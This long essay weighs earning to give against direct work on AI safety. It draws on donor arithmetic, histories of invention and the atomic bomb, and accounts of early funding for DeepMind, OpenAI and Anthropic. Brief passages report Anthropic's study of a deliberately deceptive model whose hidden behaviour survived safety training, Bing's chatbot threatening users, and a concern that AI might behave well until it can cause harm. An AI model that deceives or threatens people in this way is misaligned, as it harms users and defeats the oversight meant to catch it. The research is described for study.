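Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, and William MacAskill made a case for earning to give that applies to any cause. It is based on flexibility and on MacAskill's point that donations are harder to replace than charity work.

A donor who changes their mind can send the next gift somewhere else, but a researcher may have to retrain. For example, *So You Want to Save the World* lists dozens of open problems, many of them about giving an ideally rational machine the right goals. One is how such a machine could rewrite its own decision-making without running into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The post now has a notice at the top describing it as "very out-of-date". Someone who spent the five years after its publication mastering those problems would have had more to relearn than someone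 who funded the research.

To see roughly how much the flexibility is worth, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a line of research turns out to be useless after five years.

- A donor with ten years to give wastes half of them if the research fails, so they can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 useful years.
- A researcher who would need two years to retrain can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5.

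The donor's advantage is about 15 per cent. It falls to about 8 per cent if the donor takes a year longer than the researcher to notice the failure, which is quite likely because the researcher sees the results first. So flexibility favours donating, but it wouldn't make up for a large difference in how well someone suits the two roles.

A donor can also support a wider range of work than any one person could do. Muehlhauser's list ranged from logic and moral philosophy to technological forecasting and preventing an arms race between governments. Over a career, the software engineer from the earlier examples could pay for a logician, then a lawyer and then a campaigner, without having any of their skills.

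### What small donors can do that foundations cannot

Muehlhauser's readers were giving to an institute with few rich supporters. In 2026 most of the money for AI safety comes from a few large funders, mainly Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. If a small donor pays for projects these funders would support, that may only free some of their money for their next choice. Someone who works on AI safety policy and communications argued in 2026 that small donors should instead pay for what large funders can't or won't support, and should do it soon, before the new fortunes from AI arrive. The author was highly confident about giving early, but less sure how large the benefits were.

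One advantage of earning money to fund others is that donors with no ties to AI companies can support the organisations that investigate them. Such an organisation loses credibility if it depends on the companies' money. By this argument, METR can't accept grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it could accept a donation from an engineer with no connection to the company.

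Political work is another. Most of the money available for AI safety goes to 501(c)(3) organisations, which are American charities whose donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. The law limits how much these charities can lobby. A 501(c)(4) organisation has no such limit, but its donors get no deduction. If the engineer's top tax rate is 35 per cent, giving up $10,000 of spending lets them give about $15,400 to a charity or $10,000 to a lobbying group. Giving to the lobbying group is better only if each dollar does more than 1.54 times as much good there. The author thinks gifts to lobbying groups are badly neglected, because many donors live abroad, want the deduction or are nervous about politics.

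American law also caps direct gifts to a political campaign at $7,000 per donor. A billionaire can give a candidate no more than the engineer can, and 100 people who each give the maximum provide $700,000. But rich people can spend unlimited amounts on political advertising through groups that operate independently of the candidates, so the cap helps small donors only with the money that campaigns control themselves.

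Finally, small donors can give new projects their first funding. According to the same author, large funders are fairly good at making a second or third grant to an organisation with a record, but they are slow and cautious with untested ideas, and good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. An individual can decide in a week. If the project does well, a foundation may later fund its expansion.

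The first donor can easily get too much credit for this. Suppose the engineer gives $50,000 to a new project that has a 10 per cent chance of later attracting $2 million from a foundation. The expected further funding is $200,000, but the foundation would otherwise have spent the $2 million on something else. If its next-best option is 80 per cent as good, the gift adds only a fifth of that $200,000, or $40,000 worth. If there was also an even chance that somebody else would have paid to start the project, the figure falls to $20,000. The gift may still be worthwhile, because the project also does useful work in its first months, but these numbers don't support the author's claim that such donors can have "orders of magnitude" more impact than large grantmakers.

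Starting an organisation may also take more than initial funding. The people most capable of founding one usually have jobs already, and someone has to persuade them to leave. A founder with a family may want to know who will pay the salaries in the second year, and a small donor can't promise to cover them.

### Choosing what to fund

A donor who avoids the large funders' projects has to find others, which takes time and knowledge. When a reader asked Baez what he would do with $100,000 that he had to give to charity, he chose Médecins Sans Frontières. He explained in *John Baez on Charity* that some organisation with a lower chance of success probably offered more expected good, but that finding one he trusted would take a while and he hadn't done the work. He added that he would rather put the money in his retirement account, because the security would free him to take on riskier and potentially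 more valuable projects of his own. Muehlhauser, who told most readers to donate, listed where donations do the most good as one of the field's open problems.

Whether the search is worth the time depends on the size of the gift. If the engineer earns $400,000 a year and takes two weeks of unpaid leave to investigate projects, the search costs about $15,000. For a $150,000 gift, the search is worthwhile if the chosen project is more than about 10 per cent better than the one the engineer would have picked without looking. For a $5,000 gift, it would have to be four times as good, so spending an evening reading or letting somebody else decide would be more sensible.

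Donors who lack the expertise to choose projects can give to a fund, whose managers choose grants for many donors at once. They can also use regranting, giving a budget to someone who knows the field and letting that person spend it. Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors can back them quickly, supports regranting. Both methods solve most of the expertise problem, but they weaken the case for small donors, because if everyone relies on the same few advisers, their money goes to roughly the same projects a large funder would have chosen. Regranting weakens the case less, provided donors pick regranters who disagree with one another.

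Donors who act on their own judgement will sometimes pay for projects that do harm, such as a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against AI safety. Suppose ten people independently consider such a project and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If one donor is enough to pay for it, the chance that it goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single funder with the same judgement would have a 10 per cent chance of approving it. Having many donors also makes it more likely that someone will fund a good project that most people undervalue, which is the best argument for having them. Independent judgement is therefore safest where failure would only waste money. Before paying for a public campaign, a donor should ask whether others have turned it down and why.

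A small donor doesn't need to split their giving between charities. If each pound does two units of good at one charity and one unit at another, giving £100 to the first does 200 units of good, while splitting it equally does 150. Small gifts rarely change how much good the next pound does, so the better charity is usually still better after the first £50. A range of charities still gets funded because different donors make different choices.

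### Whether the donor keeps giving

Many people who plan to donate for decades won't do so. Friends and colleagues with high salaries make expensive habits seem normal, and a mortgage is hard to reverse. If the engineer intends to give $150,000 a year for ten years, but from the second year on has a 10 per cent chance each year of stopping for good, the expected total is about $977,000 instead of $1.5 million. (The rate is invented.)

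People also leave charity jobs, so donors quitting counts against earning to give only to the extent that they quit more often. We might expect them to, since a charity employee sees the work every day and has colleagues who care about it, whereas someone in finance may know nobody else who donates. Yudkowsky advised living on $100,000 instead of $50,000 partly because he doubted that people could keep up the stricter version. Regular payments also help. One donor to the Singularity Institute had set up an automatic monthly gift and gave extra when someone offered a match.

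A person's opinions may change while they continue to donate. A critic of AI companies' philanthropy argued in 2026 that someone who joins Anthropic because they care about AI safety will probably come to understand safety as the company does, since their colleagues and friends mostly share that view. This would feel like learning to the employee, and it might be. An engineer at Anthropic knows things about advanced AI that outsiders do not, and should change their mind when the evidence is good. But neither the employee nor anyone else can easily tell whether the evidence or the people around them changed their mind.

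### Money from AI companies

The same critic was more worried about the combined effect of many such donors. Effective altruists identified AI safety as a priority, and some went to work at AI companies. Those companies became extremely valuable, and their employees can now donate large sums to AI safety organisations, including ones that evaluate their employers.

This can affect which organisations grow even if nobody makes threats. Employees who share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic may prefer projects that are compatible with its business, such as tests that feed into its own safety policy or research that also improves its products. Groups that want the company to stop or to obey an outside authority, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, would then receive less. The critic compared this with research funded by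 tobacco companies, which delayed agreement about the harm of smoking partly through what it emphasised. An organisation can also lose the ability to criticise its donors long before it has a reason to criticise them.

The critic also set out the case against this view:

- Anthropic's employees disagree with one another. Some probably object to the company's policies, and some may give to groups that want to restrain it.
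- Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations with no ties to AI companies, such as MacArthur and Hewlett, have begun to fund it.
- Grantmaking organisations may already have rules on conflicts of interest that prevent much of the harm. The critic did not know what rules exist.

The critic answered that the employees don't all have to agree, as long as enough of them lean the same way. Government money fills only part of the gap, because a state institute can test models but can't easily campaign for a law that its ministers oppose.

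The charge is so far a prediction. If it is right, the critic says, then within five years money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40 per cent of nonprofit AI safety funding, and organisations that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit to being wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and the organisations it funded produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. A field that got 45 per cent of its money from Anthropic shares and 55 per cent from outside the industry would meet both funding thresholds, so what happens to the organisations that criticise the companies will be more informative.

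If the critic is right, the source of a donor's income matters as well as the amount. A watchdog that spends $2 million a year and refuses money from AI companies and their staff needs about 13 donors like the engineer, or 2,000 people who give $1,000 each. If the engineer took a job at an AI company that let them donate $300,000 a year instead of $150,000, most charities would be better off, but the watchdog would lose $150,000 a year.

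## What the history of technology says about individuals

The history of other technologies offers some evidence about how much individuals can change. A person might affect whether a technology ever arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, or who controls it, and some of these effects can be much larger than others. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, had a large effect on which company controlled the telephone but hardly changed when it arrived. According to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Bell filed his patent on 14 February 1876, only hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Without Bell, the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time. But Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company over them until 1879, when Bell's side won.

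### Inventions that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor.

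*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the unusual case that needs explaining. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed out the existence of multiple discoveries over the previous century and a half.

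One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other people made them again, sometimes much later. Cavendish had found the relation between voltage and current by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. If Cavendish had published, physicists could have had Ohm's law 46 years earlier. So even if a discovery is certain to be made again, one person can have a lot of influence over when it becomes available.

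Lists of multiple discoveries also have a serious weakness as evidence of inevitability, which is that they contain only the discoveries that did recur. They leave out the discoveries that one person made alone and the ones that nobody made. To see why this matters, suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible in a certain decade and that inventors come across them independently and at random. The table shows the result if the average possible invention has 0.3, 1 or 3 successful inventors. (If the average is m, the chance that nobody makes a particular invention is e⁻ᵐ.)

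| Average number of inventors | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Chance that one more inventor's success is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 741 | 222 | 37 | 74% |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 264 | 37% |
| 3 | 50 | 149 | 801 | 5% |

Even in the first row, a historian would find 37 multiple inventions per decade, enough to soon compile a longer list than Ogburn and Thomas's. Yet about three-quarters of the possible inventions would not be made in any given decade. To tell the three cases apart, the historian would need to know the share of all inventions that had more than one inventor, which is 14 per cent in the first row and 84 per cent in the last.

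Other errors make multiple discovery look rarer than it is. When somebody publishes a result, rivals who were close to it usually stop, so a discovery credited to one person might have been made by three if the first had not published. Whether two inventions count as the same also depends on how narrowly the invention is defined. *Progression of the Inevitable*, also by Kelly, cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but not all of them made a bulb that a household could use. Kelly concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again and getting the same result.

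The last column of the table matters most to someone choosing what to work on, because it shows how much less likely a success is to be new as more people pursue the same question.

### When competition limits what people can choose

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss theories they dislike. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that the view can be correct under certain conditions, and that the most important condition is the scale at which one looks. Historians looking closely can see engineers, customers and officials arguing over a design that could have turned out differently. The same history may look inevitable when viewed over centuries and across many countries.

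Dafoe attributes this to military and economic competition. People and societies try many ways of using technology. Those that gain wealth or military power from a technology grow, and the others copy them, fall behind or lose wars. Eventually, the technologies in use are mostly the ones that gave an advantage, whatever any particular person wanted. Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributions by many people also suggests that individuals have little influence. But Dafoe's argument would hold even if a single genius made each invention, because competition would still decide which inventions spread.

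A country can restrict a weapon while it faces little competition, then rearm when competition returns, as Japan did. Its rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries from the seventeenth century, while the country was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

On this account, a person's chance of bringing about a change depends heavily on how much the change costs the people who adopt it. If a safety measure adds 30 per cent to the price of a machine, a manufacturer that adopts it alone may lose its customers, and an employee who argues for it will probably fail. An engineer who finds a way to do the same thing for 1 per cent has a much better chance of changing what the whole industry does, because competition no longer works against the measure. People can also reduce the competition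 through a law or treaty that binds every competitor, but that usually takes many people.

The theory doesn't predict timing well. It may explain why every great power eventually wanted railways, but a donor can't use it to work out whether a particular gift would bring a technology forward by six months or ten years. It also doesn't imply that the winner of a race is predetermined, even if somebody was bound to win.

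### What changes when a national leader dies

A country that does well under one leader might have done equally well under another. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken used deaths in office to test whether leaders themselves affect growth. Elections and coups often follow good or bad economic times, so a change in growth after one of them is weak evidence of the leader's effect. But the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. From data on leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they studied 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents, excluding assassinations.

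They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Because growth always fluctuates, they tested whether it changed more than usual for that country. The variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher than normal. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was close to zero, as expected if successors are as likely to be worse as better.

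The size of a leader's effect can be calculated from that extra variance. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Over five years, an excess variance of 31.2 per cent implies an effect of 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, for a leader one standard deviation better than average. After ten years of this extra growth, a country would be about 16 per cent richer than it otherwise would have been. The calculation assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. The evidence is moderately strong. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time on one of the economists' tests and 6 per cent on the other.

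The effect came from the 29 autocrats, for whom it was 2.1 percentage points a year. It was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Democratic leaders may still have one, because the sample is small and the test can't detect a leader's influence if the successor is similar.

These results are evidence against the idea that a large system will do much the same thing whoever is in charge. They provide almost no evidence about junior researchers, who have less power than any prime minister and usually work under more constraints than an autocrat. If the pattern carries over to companies, a founder who controls the board should matter more than a chief executive the board can fire, and both should matter more than the engineer in the earlier examples.

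This research would also be of little help to a donor who wants to back a good leader. As Easterly and Pennings point out in *Leader Value Added*, the finding that leaders matter in general does not show how much a particular leader contributed.

### What changes when an eminent scientist dies

Scientists have a different kind of influence, since they can't order other laboratories to do anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, from a group of 12,935 who made up about the top 5 per cent of the profession. For each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find other articles on the same narrow topic. They then compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with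 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had lived.

After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had produced only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the gain outweighed the loss. The total rose by about 5 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

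The additional papers came mostly from people who had been working in other fields, and they drew on different literature from the earlier ones. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. The economists found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and to have entered the field once that person was gone.

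Measured by the number of papers, even a star was replaceable within about five years. But the star had influenced the direction of the subfield, and some of that influence held back good work by other people. Counting only the star's own publications would have missed this harm, because it fell on papers that outsiders had not yet written.

No comparable study follows the deaths of ordinary researchers. If losing a star researcher leaves total output about the same, losing a beginner would presumably be even harder to notice, at least where many people can fill the gap. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. A field with one or two thousand people has far fewer experienced outsiders who could move in, so a death or resignation might do more damage there. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields with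 very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

The results are more encouraging for a newcomer with an unusual approach than for someone who plans to extend a famous laboratory's work. They also suggest that a donor could pay capable outsiders to enter a field while its leading figures are still alive. This might not produce the same burst of influential papers, because outsiders might still be reluctant to compete with a star even if they are paid.

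### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

People worried about dangerous technologies often cite the physicist Leo Szilard as someone who foresaw one years in advance and successfully acted to reduce the risk. Katja Grace checked whether this story is true in a case study for MIRI. She concluded that Szilard's predictions were impressive but that several of his efforts changed little. MIRI listed her conclusions in *New report* (2015) with the warning that nobody had separately vetted them.

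Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. He may have wanted to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thought Szilard mainly wanted official interest and money. But nobody had discovered fission yet, and Szilard planned to begin his search with the wrong elements. Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thought there was no good reason in 1934 to believe the idea was workable. A careful donor might well have turned him down. Still, because Szilard had spent five years thinking about chain reactions, he understood at once what fission might make possible when scientists announced it in early 1939.

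#### The secrecy campaign

Szilard then asked physicists not to publish anything about chain reactions. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled that he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would work and taking precautions.

American, British and Danish physicists agreed to keep their fission measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his. He reported 3.5 neutrons released per fission (the accepted figure is now about 2.5), which implied that a chain reaction was possible. According to MIRI, his paper led several countries to begin nuclear weapons programmes. Secrecy required the agreement of everyone who could make the measurement, so one person's refusal was enough to defeat it.

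The campaign still led to a system for reviewing physics papers before publication. Governments later took it over, and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, turned it into military secrecy. Szilard and Fermi also withheld their own finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In a popular account, a faulty measurement in 1941 turned German scientists away from graphite, and the error went uncorrected because the Americans kept silent. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes that one experiment explains the German failure, and notes that the Americans came close to rejecting graphite too. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

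#### The letter to Roosevelt

In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in response. The committee received its first funds, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Wellerstein doubted that the letter had much effect on when the bomb was ready. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission, the navy was looking into it, and he thought some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee by 1940. Wellerstein admitted that this was speculative, and that the committee may have kept some scientists on the problem who would otherwise have moved to different war work.

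The turning point for the American atomic bomb project came in 1941. A British committee had concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, but the chairman of the American committee did not pass on the British report. An emissary from Britain came to find out what had happened to the report, and spent his visit persuading American science administrators that it was right. One of them, Vannevar Bush, took control of the research and secured a full production programme in late 1942. Wellerstein considered Bush probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had both the power and the will to do it.

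The emissary is a more useful example than Szilard for someone without power. He invented nothing, but he brought neglected information to a person who could act on it. Nobody knows when Bush would have heard of the report without him, so the size of his contribution is uncertain too.

Delaying the atomic bomb by months could have mattered a great deal. The first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August, so a bomb delayed by a year would probably have been finished after the war ended. Preventing the bomb altogether would have been far harder because teams in many countries knew in advance what the technology might do and were trying to build it (Ord 2022).

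Even Bush found it harder to influence who controlled the bomb than when it was built. During the war he lobbied for international control, under which the United States would give up its bombs and no country would build them in secret. The idea was popular at first, even among some military men, but people abandoned it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. We would expect this under Dafoe's theory, in which an individual's wishes matter least when giving up a weapon would leave a country exposed to its rivals.

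### Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Private money can do more to change when a technology arrives if companies and governments do not want to pay for it. In the early 1950s, many American states restricted contraception, drug companies feared boycotts, and the federal government avoided the subject. The biologist Gregory Pincus wanted to develop a contraceptive from hormones that stop ovulation, but Planned Parenthood had given him only small grants, and the drug company G. D. Searle had declined to fund the research.

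The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger introduced Pincus to Katharine McCormick, a rich widow with a biology degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1953. McCormick paid for nearly all of the work that followed, about $2 million, and followed its progress closely. Searle supplied the hormone, and American regulators approved its pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

McCormick probably did not determine whether the pill would ever exist. Chemists at another company, Syntex, had made a similar hormone in 1951, and a contraceptive based on it went on sale in the United States in 1962, two years after Searle's. But she may have brought the pill forward by more than two years, because the Syntex-based contraceptive might also have arrived later without her. Parke-Davis, which first had the American rights to Syntex's hormone, had refused to sell it as a contraceptive, and Searle's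 success showed the rest of the industry that a company could sell one without being ruined.

Speeding up the pill by even one year would have been worth a great deal. About six million American women were taking it by the mid-1960s. If McCormick's money brought the pill's whole history forward by a year, then at that level of use women gained about six million additional years on the pill, for about 33 cents of her money per year of use. She shares the credit with Pincus, his colleagues and Searle, whose work was also necessary.

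Her money also affected the pill's form. She and Sanger wanted a method that women could use without a partner's cooperation. But the first version contained far more hormone than necessary, and side effects were common. The researchers ran large trials in Puerto Rico without telling the women they were in an experiment. A donor who pays for speed can share responsibility for harms like these, and should ask how a project will treat its test subjects.

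Few donors can fund almost all of a project this large, though some could do so for a smaller one that large funders won't support. Most donors also don't have someone like Sanger, who had spent decades on the problem and had already found the scientist for McCormick to fund.

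## What particular researchers and donors have changed in AI

Several donors who feared advanced AI ended up funding the companies that now build the most powerful systems. To judge what they achieved, we have to ask what each of them did, what would probably have happened otherwise, and whether the effect was good. The last question is harder to answer than it was for the contraceptive pill, because nobody knows yet how advanced AI will turn out.

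### The first money for DeepMind

Peter Thiel was one of the Singularity Institute's largest early donors. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to meet Thiel and interest him in DeepMind, a company that would try to build general AI. His venture fund became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who matched donations to the Institute, bought a stake too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

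Few investors took general AI seriously in 2010, so without Thiel, DeepMind's founders might have needed another year or two to start, or might have given up. The wider field would have advanced anyway. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto set off the boom in neural networks with an image-recognition program they developed independently of DeepMind, and Google hired them the following year. Thiel and Tallinn therefore probably had more effect on who ran one of the leading laboratories than on when powerful AI arrived.

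Tallinn has said he invested in DeepMind partly to have a say on safety. Its founders shared some of his concern, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. But Google never publicly named the board's members, and the early investors had no vote once Google owned the company.

Someone who gave the Institute $1,000 in 2009 probably meant to pay for research on Friendly AI. The gift may have had a larger effect by helping to keep the conference going, which helped DeepMind start. No donor could have foreseen that, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

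### Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk feared that Google, with DeepMind, would control the most powerful AI on its own. In 2015 he, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit competitor. Musk gave it about $38 million. He left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026).

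Musk later sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of having "stolen a charity". A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 because he had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether they broke a promise to him.

Musk testified that OpenAI had used his "essentially free funding" to create an $800 billion company. He gave $38 million, less than a third of the nonprofit's early donations. Its other early donors gave more than $90 million, according to a 2024 statement by OpenAI. Microsoft has put more than $100 billion into its partnership with OpenAI, according to trial testimony in Mint's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI case*, but it came later, when OpenAI already had results to show. Musk's fame probably helped as much as his money, because OpenAI had to persuade researchers to turn down well-paid jobs at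 Google.

Without Musk, Altman might have started a smaller laboratory or started later, and no one knows whether it would have mattered as much. The effect was not what Musk wanted, since he lost control of OpenAI and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. His original aim was to prevent a single company from dominating AI. None does, but several now compete to build it quickly. In Dafoe's account of technology, that kind of competition makes costly precautions hard to keep up.

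### A grant for a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

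Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for more study of the policy problems AI would cause. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI advanced sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations devoted only to reducing risk. In the same year, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

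The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but what the board seat achieved is much less clear. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but there is little public evidence to settle that question. OpenAI had other large sources of money in 2017, so it would probably have survived without the grant. The seat was harder to replace, because Karnofsky would have had no vote without it.

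The grant may also have done harm by making OpenAI look like a responsible employer to people who worried about AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to assess the company impartially.

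### Leaving to found Anthropic

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Dario Amodei argued that the risks depend on how companies build AI, and that a careful company could lower them for the whole industry, as he later put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Singularity Institute who was by then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, later represented that round's investors on Anthropic's board. So two people from the Institute's circle had helped a second leading AI company. By July 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, according to Vox. The first round made up less than 9 per cent of that total, while Google had invested about $400 million.

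Anthropic's founders had a strong record at OpenAI, and other investors would probably have backed them if Tallinn had declined. But those investors might have wanted more control and less emphasis on safety. Anthropic instead adopted an unusual structure in which a trust, whose members own no shares, would eventually choose three of its five directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The early investors may therefore have affected how Anthropic is run more than whether it exists.

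The effect of Anthropic's founders is harder to estimate. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would have sped up its work instead, so counting all of Anthropic's output would overstate how much they accelerated the field. But by leaving, they added a competitor to the industry and attracted money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Anthropic defended itself in 2023 by arguing that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Vox that a shortage of experiments on such models was holding the research back. In one project, researchers would train a version of Claude to be deceptive and then check whether standard safety training removed the deception. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that the hidden behaviour could survive the training and was most persistent in the largest models. Researchers without access to large models would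 have found this hard to establish.

### Learning from human feedback

The standard training in that experiment included a method that Christiano and others had developed at OpenAI, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful or polite. RLHF then changes its behaviour in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
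2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score.
3. Further training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

In a common version, if the reward model gives two answers scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73 per cent.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, described and defended his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full-time in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team to apply the method to language models, and Christiano took over the team when Irving left.

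Christiano did not expect simple RLHF to be enough for very capable systems. People can't easily judge the consequences of everything an AI does, and a system might behave well until it was able to cause trouble too quickly for anyone to respond. He wanted to develop better methods, such as letting AI systems help people check other AI systems. Most of these methods also rely on learning from costly human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. He hoped that showing it worked would lead people to take on the harder problems.

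#### The charge that it sped up commercial AI

RLHF also makes AI more useful to customers. Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He thought that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

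Christiano thought RLHF deserved much less of the credit. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on well-written example conversations would have had a similar effect. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on human demonstrations and ratings without full RLHF, and he considered its RLHF-trained successor only modestly better. A commenter noted that the two models might also have learned from different text, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

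The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 insulted and threatened some users, which Habryka took as support for his view. An observer outside the company guessed that Microsoft had used the next-best training method. If so, that method produced something too erratic to sell. But a rushed release could also explain the failure.

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect in the discussion below Christiano's post. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that as plausible, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money might matter three to five times as much per dollar as the average investment, because more of it would go directly to general AI. Multiplying Christiano's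 guess by that range gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than this.

Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including some on early language models, had accelerated AI over that period by a few tenths of a per cent, or a few days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

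Christiano thought somebody else would have developed RLHF without him. He argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good." Habryka answered that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have stayed away from the work if people had warned him. Another commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that most scientific work matters because it happens sooner or in a different way than it otherwise would have.

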